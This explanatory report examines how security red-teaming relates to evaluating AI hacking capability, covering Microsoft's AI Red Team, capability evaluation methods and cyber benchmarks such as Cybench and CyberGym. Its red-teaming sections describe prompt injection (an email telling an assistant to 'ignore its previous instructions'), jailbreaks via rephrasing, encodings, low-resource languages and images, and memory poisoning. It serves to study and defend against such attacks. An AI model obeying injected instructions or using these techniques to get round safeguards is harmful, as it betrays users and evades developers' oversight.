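# Security red-teaming experience and the evaluation of AI cyber-offense capability

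## Penetration testing, AI red teaming and capability evaluation

Before AI developers release a new model, they test whether it could help someone do serious damage. They focus mainly on hacking, help with biological or chemical weapons, and autonomous action that people might struggle to control. Several developers give part of this work to teams that grew out of computer security, where companies pay people to break into their systems and explain how they did it. Whether that experience prepares a team to evaluate an AI model for each of these dangers depends on what the team is measuring, and people use "red teaming" for several different kinds of test.

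### What a penetration tester does

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find and report its weaknesses. NIST, the US standards institute, divides the work into four phases in its 2008 guide to security testing. In the first, planning, the testers and the client set goals, and management approves the test before it begins. They also agree on a scope and rules of engagement. In the Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, a guide for practitioners, the scope defines what the testers may attack and the rules define how. The UK government's manual page *Vulnerability and penetration testing* requires explicit consent from any supplier whose software the test will cover. It also calls for testers to agree in advance to stop immediately if they disrupt the service.

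The next phase is discovery, in which the testers collect host names, network addresses, employees' names and software version numbers, and compare what they find with databases of known vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw that weakens a system's security. At this stage the flaws are only suspected, so in the attack phase the testers try to exploit each one. An exploit is the input or program that takes advantage of a flaw. For example, a website might paste whatever a visitor types straight into a database query. The tester types database commands into the form, and if the database runs them, the vulnerability is real. A successful exploit usually lets the testers see more of the network, so they return to discovery and work outwards from there. At the end they write a report that describes the weaknesses, rates the risk and recommends fixes.

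NIST expects penetration testers to have extensive knowledge of networks and operating systems, advanced knowledge of vulnerabilities and exploits, and some skill at evading detection. These skills seem useful for judging a model that hacks. A penetration test can also indicate how sophisticated an attacker would have to be to get in, which is close to what an AI evaluator wants to know. But a penetration test takes the attacker's skill as given and assesses the target, while an evaluation of a model's hacking ability assesses the attacker. The evaluators often build the target themselves, with a flaw they already know about.

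### Three jobs under one name

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) recount in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that the US military was already using the term "red team" in the 1960s for a group that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour. AI developers later borrowed the term from computer security. In AI, red teaming means adversarial probing of a model or product to find ways to attack it, misuse it or make it behave harmfully, but practice is even broader than this definition. Feffer and colleagues compared six publicly reported exercises, including ones at Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found goals ranging from specific national security risks to "harmful" behaviour of any kind. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed in 2025 that testers often use "red teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation", which means testing a system to find out what it can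 do.

A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. A company has built a model into an assistant that summarises email, and it hires three teams.

One team attacks the assistant using a method from Microsoft's red-teaming work, described in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). A scammer sends an email with hidden text that tells the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and show the user a malicious link. This attack, called prompt injection, works because language models often fail to distinguish the system's instructions from the data they are reading. The team reports that an outsider can hijack the assistant. A penetration tester would recognise nearly everything about this job. The finding is about the product, and the company can close this route to the user by stripping links out of the summaries, without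 changing the model.

Another team ignores the email assistant and directly asks the model to write malware or plan a break-in. When the model refuses, the team rephrases the request, invents a cover story or hides the request in an encoding. This is a safeguard test, which checks whether a model's refusals and filters hold. Suppose the model refuses all 500 attempts.

The last team receives a copy of the model with the refusals removed. It gives the model a hacker's usual tools and has it try to break into 50 machines built for the test. The model gets into 40. This is a dangerous-capability evaluation, a structured measurement of whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm.

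So the assistant is easy to hijack, the refusals hold, and the model is a capable hacker. These results are compatible, but no one could have predicted any of them from the others. If the company then announced that it had "red-teamed the model for cyber risk" and found it safe, it might be relying only on the 500 refusals.

In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect likely misuse and stop the main model from responding. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyber defenders, had those cyber safeguards lifted. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on the company's offensive hacking tasks. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model.

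The zero has to be read with care because nobody in those runs was trying to get round the safeguards, which Anthropic tested separately. An external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across the board, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief testing window. A jailbreak technique then prompted US export controls on the models. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that they returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". The assessment of the safeguards had changed twice within weeks, but adding a classifier does not change a model's underlying hacking ability.

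Anthropic has kept the arrangement in its later releases, up to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, which reports the pre-release tests, also has separate sections for capability evaluations and safeguard tests in the cyber chapter, and covers prompt injection under the safety of agents. However, Mythos 5.1 still refuses openly malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models do, so an evaluator who wants to measure ability alone would do better with a "helpful-only" version, a copy without any safeguards.

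Developers need the capability result even when their safeguards are good, because it shows how much harm could follow if the safeguards fail or someone steals the model. CSET suggests that guardrail tests should perhaps always include an unguarded version of the same model for comparison. This would also show whether the guardrails are preventing anything, since a model that fails to produce a working exploit with its refusals on may be refusing because of its training or may lack the ability.

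### Red teaming is not benchmarking

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which the company formally established in 2018, makes a related distinction. Bullwinkel and colleagues list "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking" as one of eight lessons from testing over 100 products. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method, so anyone can run several models through it and compare them.

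Their first reason is that benchmarks measure harms that somebody has already defined. When a model gains a new ability, such as being more persuasive, there may be no dataset for the harm it could do, and a red team has to work out what that harm would look like. The second reason is that risk depends on context. The same model might help one customer with creative writing and summarise patient records for another. The second use is far riskier, but the model's benchmark score would be the same for both. Red teaming takes much more human effort than benchmarking, and its results are harder to compare. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary, since a problem that a red team finds can become the basis of a new benchmark. At Microsoft, partner teams run the safety benchmarks.

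This lesson also applies to dangerous capabilities, although strictly it is about safety benchmarks, and the ones the Microsoft team names do not test hacking skill. Comparing this year's model with last year's requires the same tasks, the same scoring and a record of the conditions. The red team leaves this sort of work to its colleagues, so red-teaming experience does not by itself provide practice in measurement.

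The two kinds of work also differ in what their results can prove. A red team can show that a weakness exists, but CSET points out that failing to find one does not prove there is none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the outcome can depend heavily on who is on the team, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available to the model. Benchmarks avoid only some of these problems. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that for frequent harms, a clean result on a modestly sized benchmark is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure. For rare and catastrophic harms, current benchmarks are too small by several orders of magnitude.

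### The steps of a capability evaluation

A capability evaluation has six steps: threat model, task, environment, elicitation, scoring and risk judgement. The middle steps are fairly well documented. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside testers that covers everything from defining a test's purpose to debugging its results. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The guide mainly concerns tests that software can grade, but many of its practices apply more widely.

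A threat model states who might cause harm, with what resources, and how. For example, a criminal with little training might use a model to break into a hospital's network and encrypt its patient records. The International Network tells evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose any test, and then to define exactly what they are measuring and what they are leaving out. "Hacking ability" is too vague a definition, but a team can test "exploiting known flaws in web servers without human help", and the narrower wording limits what the team may claim afterwards.

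The task is a piece of the threat that a model can attempt. In cyber evaluations, it is often a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, a hacking puzzle that the solver completes by recovering a hidden string, the flag. For example, the designer might put the flag in an administrator's account behind a faulty login page, so that only someone who gets past the login can read it. Puzzles that every model solves, or that no model solves, don't help compare models. Another problem is that a model may have seen the solution to a published puzzle in training.

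A single isolated machine may be enough to test a model on one puzzle. For an attack in several stages, evaluators use a cyber range, a simulated computer network. The model might start on a receptionist's computer, find a saved password and have to use it to reach the payroll server. Mistakes in the test environment can produce false successes. The International Network warns of models that look up the answers online or find solution files left on the test machine.

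Elicitation means trying to get a model's best possible performance through prompts, tools, fine-tuning or more computation. If a model fails a puzzle when it has one chance to write an answer, but solves it when it can run commands and read the error messages, the first result was a poor measure of its ability. Much of the difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Anthropic reports that its earlier models struggled to play the video game Pokémon FireRed even with a harness that supplied extra tools, while Fable 5 finished the game with a minimal harness that only showed it the screen.

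Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, while tuning prompts on the same puzzles used for the reported score makes it look stronger, because the prompts come to suit those puzzles. The International Network counts this second error among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five items, tuning on 70 to 80 per cent of the set, and keeping the remaining 20 to 30 per cent unseen until the final run. It also asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. Routine penetration testing includes little that resembles these practices, because a way into a system is a valid finding even if the tester found it by a lucky guess.

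When a task has a flag, the model either recovers it or does not, but evaluators still have to decide how many tries to allow. A model that succeeds on one try in five will succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 89 per cent of the time, so it could score 20 or 89 per cent depending on the rule. Written answers are harder to score. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models can grade other models' answers on simple matters such as hate speech but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons-related science, where they say only subject experts can judge accurately. Microsoft's team has called in such experts for material that it could not assess itself.

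If the threat model includes a person, the evaluators also need to measure uplift, which is how much more that person can do with the model than with their other resources alone. If 20 per cent of novices complete a task with a search engine, and 35 per cent of a similar group complete it with both the search engine and the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Reporting only the 35 per cent would overstate the model's effect. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team exercises tend to end as soon as harmful content appears, and reports on them rarely include a comparison group without the model. A jailbreak that extracts alarming instructions therefore doesn't show whether anyone could use them, or could have found them elsewhere.

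The final step is to judge risk from the scores. The International Network's guide does not cover how to interpret results. Developers usually judge them against a capability threshold, a level of ability at which their own policy requires further review or protection. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. In September 2026 the company judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 was above CB-1 and below CB-2. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

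## What Microsoft's AI Red Team has tested since 2018

Microsoft's AI Red Team began by attacking machine learning systems much as other security teams attack servers. It now also looks at mental health harms, biological weapons and AI systems that might evade human control. Most of its published work, though, concerns products and safeguards. The clearest published case of the team measuring a model's abilities is a measurement of hacking ability that dates from July 2026.

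Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it established its AI Red Team in 2018. Susanna Ray, writing for the company, gives the same year and says Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed the team from cybersecurity experts. According to CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), Siva Kumar, who still leads the team, launched it in 2019. The difference may only reflect the time between forming the team and starting work. Either way, the team began several years before the chatbots that now take up much of its time.

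### From classifiers to chatbots

The team was initially concerned with the confidentiality, integrity and availability of machine learning systems. Security professionals use these three properties to classify attacks on any computer system, and they apply fairly directly to machine learning. An attacker who copies a bank's fraud-detection model breaks its confidentiality, one who disguises a stolen-card payment so that the model accepts it as legitimate breaks its integrity, and one who floods the model with requests until it stops responding breaks its availability. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that in 2019 the job would have been to imitate hostile states and other sophisticated attackers.

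The team's early tools all treated the AI model as the target of attack. In 2020 Microsoft released Counterfit, which automates security tests of AI systems, and worked with MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, on a matrix of the ways to attack machine learning. A framework for assessing AI security risks followed in 2021. There was no need to test whether a model such as a fraud detector could break into a network.

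GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, made many of these tools obsolete because the team's existing attacks did not work on large language models. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that "we had to retool completely". The team also rebuilt its methods and had to reconsider what its job was.

Language models were difficult to test partly because they are probabilistic. In traditional red teaming, the same technique used on the same input generally gives the same result, but a prompt that fails against a chatbot may succeed on the next attempt. The team therefore began to run several rounds of attacks within one operation. A tester who reports that an attack works now also has to report how often it works, a step towards measurement that security teams had rarely needed before.

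The team now imitates hostile states and also what Siva Kumar calls "a teenager with a potty mouth", because curious users with no special training found many of the most important jailbreaks. It also considers users who mean no harm, since a chatbot can give dangerous advice to someone in distress even when there is no attacker. A penetration tester would normally have no reason to look for that.

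Before Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search assistant built on GPT-4, in 2023, experts in "responsible AI", the company's term for concerns such as fairness, reliability and harmful content, red-teamed the underlying model. Dozens of security and responsible AI experts then spent hundreds of hours probing the product. Microsoft explained that testing the model helps establish what it can do and how people could misuse it, while testing the application shows how the whole product fails. So the company already saw assessing capability as part of red teaming in 2023, and for GPT-4 it gave that job to people from outside security. Its account gave no measurements of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities.

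### Products and people

By January 2025, when Bullwinkel and colleagues published their lessons, the team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Apps and features made up 45 per cent of the products, models 24 per cent, plugins 16 per cent and copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants, 15 per cent. About three-quarters of the products were therefore software built around a model. What an attacker or an ordinary user can make such a product do usually matters more than the model's maximum ability.

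Microsoft's AI Red Team found that real attackers tend to use simple methods such as basic prompt injections and jailbreaks, SC Media reported. They seldom use gradient-based attacks, which use the model's internal mathematics to search for the most effective input. In one of the team's cases, an image with malicious instructions written across it was enough to jailbreak a model that can read pictures. The team therefore recommends that testers concentrate on simple, realistic attacks. This advice suits a company deciding which weaknesses in its products to fix, but it is poor preparation for elicitation, where the easiest method may reveal little of what a model can do.

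Most of the team's experience is also more recent than its founding date suggests. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) reports more than 100 operations in 2025, 1.5 times as many as the year before. That implies about 67 operations in 2024, which would be most of the roughly 80 the team had counted by January 2025. If so, the team did only a small part of its work before large language models arrived.

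The team now includes a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist, and Siva Kumar presents these appointments as a response to its wider remit. Tori Westerhoff, who leads its operations, has a background in cognitive neuroscience, according to The AI Summit's *From Neuroscience to AI Security* (2025). The team's founders came from security, but Microsoft evidently decided that security skills did not cover everything it wanted the team to examine, so it would be misleading to treat the team's present record as a pure test of what penetration testers can do.

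One bioweapons specialist can help a team ask better questions and recognise an alarming answer, but running a biological evaluation takes more people, which is one reason the team has called in outside experts. Microsoft (2025) described the case studies from its first 100 products as covering traditional security, responsible AI and psychosocial harms (harm to people's mental health and relationships), and did not list biological capability.

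Microsoft's AI Red Team remains separate from its conventional red team, which tests the company's ordinary software and networks. Pete Bryan, the AI team's technical lead, told CSO Online that the two teams work together increasingly closely because of agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take actions for a user. An agent with access to a company's databases has the usual flaws of connected software as well as the unpredictability of a language model. Bryan expects the distinction between the two kinds of red teaming to fade eventually.

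### How the Frontier Governance Framework works

Microsoft first published its procedure for dangerous capabilities, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in February 2025 and revised it a year later. The framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. The revision added loss of control and harmful manipulation, but Microsoft is still working out how to test models for these two risks and how much of each to accept.

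Microsoft first screens a large new model with what it calls a leading indicator assessment, which uses general-purpose benchmarks in six areas: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, long-context reasoning, spatial understanding, autonomy and tool use, and advanced software engineering. Microsoft treats these abilities as precursors to dangerous ones, reasoning that a model that is poor at science and programming is unlikely to be an expert weapons adviser or hacker. The benchmarks don't directly test whether the model can write an exploit or help with a pathogen.

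Microsoft runs the screening during pre-training, at the end of pre-training, after post-training and before deployment. After that it screens the model at least every six months, because new tools or fine-tuning can add abilities. A benchmark qualifies for the screening only if the best models typically score below 70 per cent on it, so that a higher score can serve as a warning.

A model that shows frontier-level ability gets a deeper capability assessment, which has three parts. The first is a capability evaluation, in which testers look directly for the tracked abilities through adversarial testing and systematic measurement. They must record their methods, their assumptions and any doubts about the evaluation's validity. The second part, done alongside the first, is elicitation. Testers might fine-tune the model on the dangerous skill, connect it to the most useful tools or have several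 copies work together, and their effort should reflect the resources of the attackers in the threat model. The third is a wider risk assessment, which considers how much the model adds to the tools and information people can already get, including models anyone can download.

Internal experts who are independent of the model's developers decide whether to involve outside experts, who may run evaluations themselves or review Microsoft's own tests. Microsoft then rates the model low, medium, high or critical for each capability. A high or critical rating requires further review and protections, and Microsoft then evaluates the model again. Executives can approve the release only once the rating falls to low or medium. Microsoft commits to pausing if it cannot reduce the risk enough.

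As written, this is a full capability evaluation of the kind described in the previous section, and parts of it are more demanding than red teaming as the AI Red Team has usually described it. But the framework does not name the team, so it is unclear which of these steps the team is responsible for.

The screening stage is the weakest part of the design. It relies on general benchmarks, which are a good warning only if dangerous skills rise together with general ones. A small model trained intensively on security work could be very capable at hacking but have ordinary scores in mathematics or spatial reasoning. Microsoft acknowledges part of this problem and intends to move towards screening for dangerous capabilities directly as evaluations improve. The screening is also limited to models that fall under frontier AI laws such as the EU AI Act, and models that Microsoft has fine-tuned using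 more than a third of the computation used to train the original, so a model with lighter fine-tuning could fall outside both rules.

### MAI-Thinking-1: a test of safeguards

Two releases in the summer of 2026 show what the team does. In June the company's Microsoft AI group published a technical report on MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model it had trained from scratch. The model solved 52.8 per cent of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a hard test of software engineering, which put it close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its coding ability was therefore strong enough to make its hacking ability worth measuring.

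Two groups red-teamed the model. Its developers ran an internal programme with their own safety researchers and recruited annotators, who worked through more than 2,170 adversarial scenarios in 25 policy categories. Each scenario lasted five to ten conversational turns, long enough for a tester to start innocently and escalate. A tester might, for instance, claim to be a doctor or present a harmful request as part of a novel. The programme did not cover the model's use of tools as an agent.

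The AI Red Team and outside vendors worked independently of that programme. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, the company directed them to areas where fixed tests are weakest: automated attacks, code and cyber misuse, psychosocial and mental health harms, and languages other than English. The report does not separate the team's findings from the vendors'.

The independent testers found two weaknesses that Microsoft AI describes in some detail. The first was a vulnerability to Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a technique in which an attacking language model generates many versions of a harmful request, discards the unpromising ones and keeps refining the rest. The developers then used the technique to produce new training examples, and they report that it succeeds much less often. The second was that the model answered requests in languages with relatively little training data (Yoruba,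 Telugu, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Malay) that it reliably refused in English. Further training closed much of the gap in the languages the developers targeted.

These findings about safeguards are useful, and someone with a security background would be well prepared to make them. They do not show whether the answers in Khmer were correct or would have helped anyone do harm.

Microsoft AI acknowledges this limit and puts "structured dangerous-capability / uplift evaluations" out of scope for the release. The company's internal safety tests cover cyber harm and CBRN weapons, with an automated judge scoring how safely the model answers sensitive requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. These are also safeguard tests, so a good score does not show how much the model knows about, for example, nerve agents.

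The report's chapter on red teaming gives no reason for the exclusion and does not mention the Frontier Governance Framework. The size of the model suggests a possible explanation. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model learns from. MAI-Thinking-1 has about 35 billion active parameters, and Microsoft trained it on 33.55 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning:

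6 × (35 × 10⁹) × (33.55 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This estimate puts MAI-Thinking-1 somewhat below that threshold, but it leaves out reinforcement learning. The model may therefore have been outside the framework's scope, in which case the company's procedure did not call for a deeper assessment. Microsoft may also have run the screening without publishing it. The report's best-known scores would not settle the matter, because the model scored 97 per cent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, which makes that benchmark too easy to meet the framework's standard for a leading indicator.

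Microsoft first released MAI-Thinking-1 to a small group of customers and did not open a public preview until August, which left time for more testing. In its transparency report, the company names harmful content, agentic risks and cyber misuse as the main risks it set out to measure and manage for the model. Microsoft has not disclosed anything it learned about the model's offensive cyber ability between June and August.

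### MAI-Cyber-1-Flash: a test of hacking ability

The July release, described in Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), was a very different model. It is small, with 5 billion active parameters, and Microsoft fine-tuned it to find, confirm and repair vulnerabilities. It works inside MDASH, a larger system that combines several models to scan software for flaws. The leader of FORGE Labs, a Microsoft security research group, explains MDASH in the company's *From research to reality*. Only selected customers can use the model, and only through MDASH.

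After training was complete, the AI Red Team ran a four-part assessment. It began with benchmarks for malware generation, vulnerability discovery in critical infrastructure, the development of complete exploits, and long tasks that require multi-step planning. The team ran these in an environment with no connection to the internet or Microsoft's live systems. Microsoft calls the benchmarks leading indicators of cyber capability, and they measure dangerous capabilities much more directly than the framework's general reasoning tests do.

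The team then attacked the safeguards with PyRIT, its automated red-teaming software. An autonomous system generated and adapted the attacks, drawing on more than a million multi-turn jailbreak conversations. Microsoft has not said how often the attacks succeeded, so outsiders can infer very little about the strength of the safeguards from the scale of the testing.

In the hands-on part, Microsoft security experts tried to elicit the model's abilities in autonomy, tool use and long-horizon reasoning, and considered how someone could apply them in a cyber operation. They also placed the model in realistic workflows with people involved throughout. A model might fail to complete an attack alone but still produce partial results that a skilled person could combine into an attack. An experienced penetration tester is well suited to notice this, having combined such results before. Microsoft does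 not describe a comparison with people working without the model, so the exercise could reveal a route to harm but would not measure uplift.

Finally, an independent third party, which Microsoft does not name, made its own assessment and reported no critical-severity findings. In security testing, "critical" is the highest severity rating for a flaw, so the assessment may still have found less severe ones. Severity ratings are also an odd way to report a model's capability, because the ability to write exploits is a matter of degree and there may be no particular flaw to rate.

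Microsoft published scores from several public benchmarks with the model:

| Benchmark | What ran | What the benchmark tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVEBench | The model alone | Exploiting real flaws in web applications | 0.314 |
| CyberSecEval 4 | The model alone | Threat intelligence; malware analysis | 0.553; 0.33 |
| CRSBench | The model alone | The full sequence of work in an automated vulnerability-finding system | 0.651 |
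| ExploitGym | The model alone | Writing exploits for operating system kernels, ordinary programs and browsers | 0 in all three |
| CyberGym | MDASH, before and after adding the model | Analysing real vulnerabilities in 188 software projects | 88.4%, rising to 95.95% |

"Alone" here means with a lightweight harness that let the model use a terminal. Microsoft does not say whether the AI Red Team produced any of these figures, and it gives no separate results for the four areas the team benchmarked.

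The most impressive number in the table is the CyberGym score, which is for MDASH after Microsoft replaced 80 per cent of the system's models with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. CyberGym has more than 1,500 tasks, of which the system failed roughly 175 before the change and about 60 after it. This is good evidence that the new model is useful in MDASH. It does not show how the model would perform on CyberGym without the other models and the software that coordinates them, and Microsoft reports no such score.

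The model's zeros on ExploitGym could mean that it cannot write these exploits, that it declines to, or that a basic terminal harness did not give it enough support. Refusal is possible because Microsoft tested the released version, whose safety training had taught it to carry out defensive tasks such as patching and to avoid offensive ones such as deploying malware. Blanket refusal seems unlikely, though, because the same version exploited web application flaws often enough to score 0.314 on CVEBench. Inability is the most natural explanation for a model this small, but confirming it would require testing a helpful-only version, which Microsoft does not report having done.

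Microsoft's own framework supports the same conclusion, since it lists fine-tuning a model on the dangerous skill as one way to elicit its full ability. The AI Red Team's experts tried to elicit more from MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, but Microsoft does not describe their techniques or say how much they improved its performance. It also does not give the model one of the framework's ratings for offensive cyber operations. Microsoft's account shows that the team performed a capability evaluation and outlines it, but does not give enough detail to judge how thorough it was.

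Nobody outside Microsoft can say how much of the difference between June and July comes from a change in the team's methods. The MAI-Thinking-1 report covers a general-purpose model, while the July product was a cybersecurity tool, and releasing it without testing its hacking ability would have been hard to defend. The larger, general-purpose model might still pose the greater risk, but Microsoft has published less about what attackers could do with it than about what they could do with the smaller model.

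### Biology, autonomy and persuasion

The team's stated remit goes well beyond hacking. In March 2026, Fast Company's *This Microsoft security team stress-tests AI for its worst-case scenarios* described its work as ranging from loss of control to chemical, biological and nuclear threats. A talk by Siva Kumar was to explain how to probe for "frontier harms such as persuasion and self-replication", according to its abstract on Black Hat MEA's *Ram Shankar* page. The BlueHat Podcast's *Ignore Ram Shankar Siva Kumar's Previous Directions* (2025) introduces a keynote in which he discusses persuasive AI and memory poisoning, where an attacker plants false information in an agent's memory for the agent to rely on later.

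These descriptions are good evidence that the team considers such dangers part of its job, but weak evidence about how it tests for them. A team could "probe for self-replication" by asking a chatbot to describe how it would copy itself, or by giving an agent a server and some credentials and seeing whether it manages to do so, but only the second test would measure the ability.

According to the transparency report, Microsoft added benchmarks for biology research ability and for agents to its internal testing platform over the past year. The report lists this platform under systematic measurement, separately from the AI Red Team's adversarial testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues described the same division for safety benchmarks. Microsoft also worked with eight firms and government research institutes that have deep expertise in areas including biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and with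 ten firms that have more general experience of AI risk and red teaming.

Microsoft tests models for abilities related to biology and uses outside specialists to assess the most severe risks. Its account of this work includes no scores, names of the models tested or mention of an uplift study. Under its framework, the company limits what it publishes to avoid spreading hazardous information and to protect commercially sensitive material. A detailed report on where a model succeeds and fails in weapons-related biology could help someone who wants to cause harm. The lack of published detail is therefore poor evidence that Microsoft did little, but it also means that the team's biology testing cannot support any claim about how well people from a security background do such testing.

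Microsoft trained its cyber model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, to forget material that could help with weapons development and other harmful tasks unrelated to cyber defence. This could be a valuable protection, since the model's users don't need that knowledge. But Microsoft does not publish a test of what the model knew before and after this training, which would show whether the forgetting worked.

Microsoft is also involving more outside testers. In July 2026 it announced the External Red Team Alliance, a partnership with 18 universities on six continents. Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, presents the alliance as a way to bring in researchers and regional experts. Microsoft also has agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute that let evaluators with national security expertise examine its models. In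 *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), a policy paper from December, Microsoft called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, partly because governments hold expertise and sensitive data that are especially valuable for this work.

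## Capture-the-flag and exploitation tests

Most published figures for a model's hacking ability come from tests like CyberGym and ExploitGym, which are among the public benchmarks Microsoft used to test MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. In a capture-the-flag suite, a model solves hacking puzzles. In a reproduction test, it has to trigger a known flaw in real software. In an exploitation test, it has to use a flaw to gain something an attacker would want, such as the ability to run commands on someone else's machine.

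Building items for these suites involves a lot of security work. The builder chooses a realistic flaw, gets an old, vulnerable version of the software running, and writes a check that detects a successful attack. The builder also has to estimate how hard the item is for people and look for ways to pass it without doing what it is supposed to test. A mistake in any of these steps can make a model look stronger or weaker than it is.

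### Hacking puzzles: Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 puzzles from four hacking competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The model receives a short statement of the goal, some files and a computer running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. In many puzzles it can also reach a separate target machine over the network.

One of the puzzles is a website that asks for a username, a password and a series of one-time codes. The model gets a copy of the site's source code, where the programmer has left the login details by mistake. A second mistake lets an attacker get past the one-time codes. The model's copy contains only a dummy flag, so the model has to carry out the attack to get the real flag from the target machine. A program then compares the string the model submits with the correct answer, which takes almost no effort and leaves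 no room for evaluators to disagree about the result.

Making sure that the puzzle works is harder. Zhang and colleagues found that many puzzles cannot be built or solved as published, because they may depend on numerous files and servers. They therefore added a solution script to every task and ran the scripts automatically to confirm that each task could be solved. Without this check, a model might fail only because a server was down. People who have played in or organised competitions are well prepared to write such scripts.

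Competitions also provide an estimate of each puzzle's difficulty, because they record how long the first team took to solve it. In Cybench these times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, and they predicted the results of the 2024 models well. Without hints, the models succeeded in most of their attempts at puzzles that the fastest team had solved within 11 minutes, and solved none that had taken longer. But a first-solve time reflects only the fastest team, so it may be a poor guide to how long an ordinary professional would need. It also depends on who entered and which puzzles they tried first.

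By 2026, Cybench was of little use for comparing the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of it when allowed 30 tries per puzzle, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all of it on the first try, according to the website AI World. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, 20 months after Cybench appeared, and had already concluded from the Opus 4.6 results that Cybench could no longer track progress.

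The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs its own puzzle suite and reports success separately for each level of difficulty, including "technical non-expert" and "apprentice". This lets evaluators see progress on the hard puzzles after models have solved the easy ones. Setting the levels requires deciding what an apprentice, for example, should be able to do, and people who have trained junior testers are well placed to judge that.

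### Reproducing known flaws: CyberGym

Competition organisers invent most of their puzzles, but *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 flaws from the history of 188 real software projects. The median project has more than 1,100 files and nearly 390,000 lines of code. The model receives a short description of a flaw and the source code from before the fix. It has to produce a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. It can submit inputs to a running copy of the program, see what happens and try again.

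The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs open-source programs on random inputs and records the inputs that trigger errors. It relies on sanitizers, checks built into a program that stop it and report an error when it does something unsafe, such as reading memory it should not touch. For each flaw, OSS-Fuzz has already recorded an input that triggers it and the day the flaw disappeared. To find the exact patch, the CyberGym team tested versions from that day, halving the range each time, until they found the first one that no longer crashed.

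One item in CyberGym concerns an image-processing program. The description names the function that reads a particular animated image format and explains that the program goes wrong when one block of the file is too short. An agent running GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, searches the source code for the function and works out how the block should look. It also finds a valid sample image among the project's test files. The first malformed image it builds and submits has no effect. The agent then makes a small change to the file, and the program crashes. The sanitizer reports a read past the end of a block of memory.

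The agent has caused a crash, but it has not yet passed. The grader runs the same image through the patched version of the program. This version does not crash, so the image must have triggered the flaw that the patch removed, and the grader records a success. If the patched version had also crashed, the grader would have recorded a failure, because the image had probably triggered some other flaw.

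The check is objective, but it depends on the patch being complete. Across their experiments, Wang and colleagues collected 759 inputs that crashed a patched version, and they found 18 cases in which the developers had not fully fixed the original flaw. In these cases, a model could have reproduced the right flaw and still failed. The team replaced the patched versions with later ones in which the flaw was fully fixed. Software can flag similar crashes, but the researchers had to inspect them by hand to decide whether they had the same cause. Vulnerability researchers do this work routinely, but someone unfamiliar with incomplete patches might never have corrected the grader.

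The CyberGym team used GPT-4.1 to turn the developers' notes on each patch into a description and to reject notes that were too vague. People checked 300 items and found the filter 96 per cent precise. The benchmark doesn't include human solving times for individual items, although earlier research found that experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report. The team used the length of the known triggering input as a rough guide to difficulty. In 2025, the two models they examined this way succeeded only about 10 per cent of the time when that input was longer than 100 bytes.

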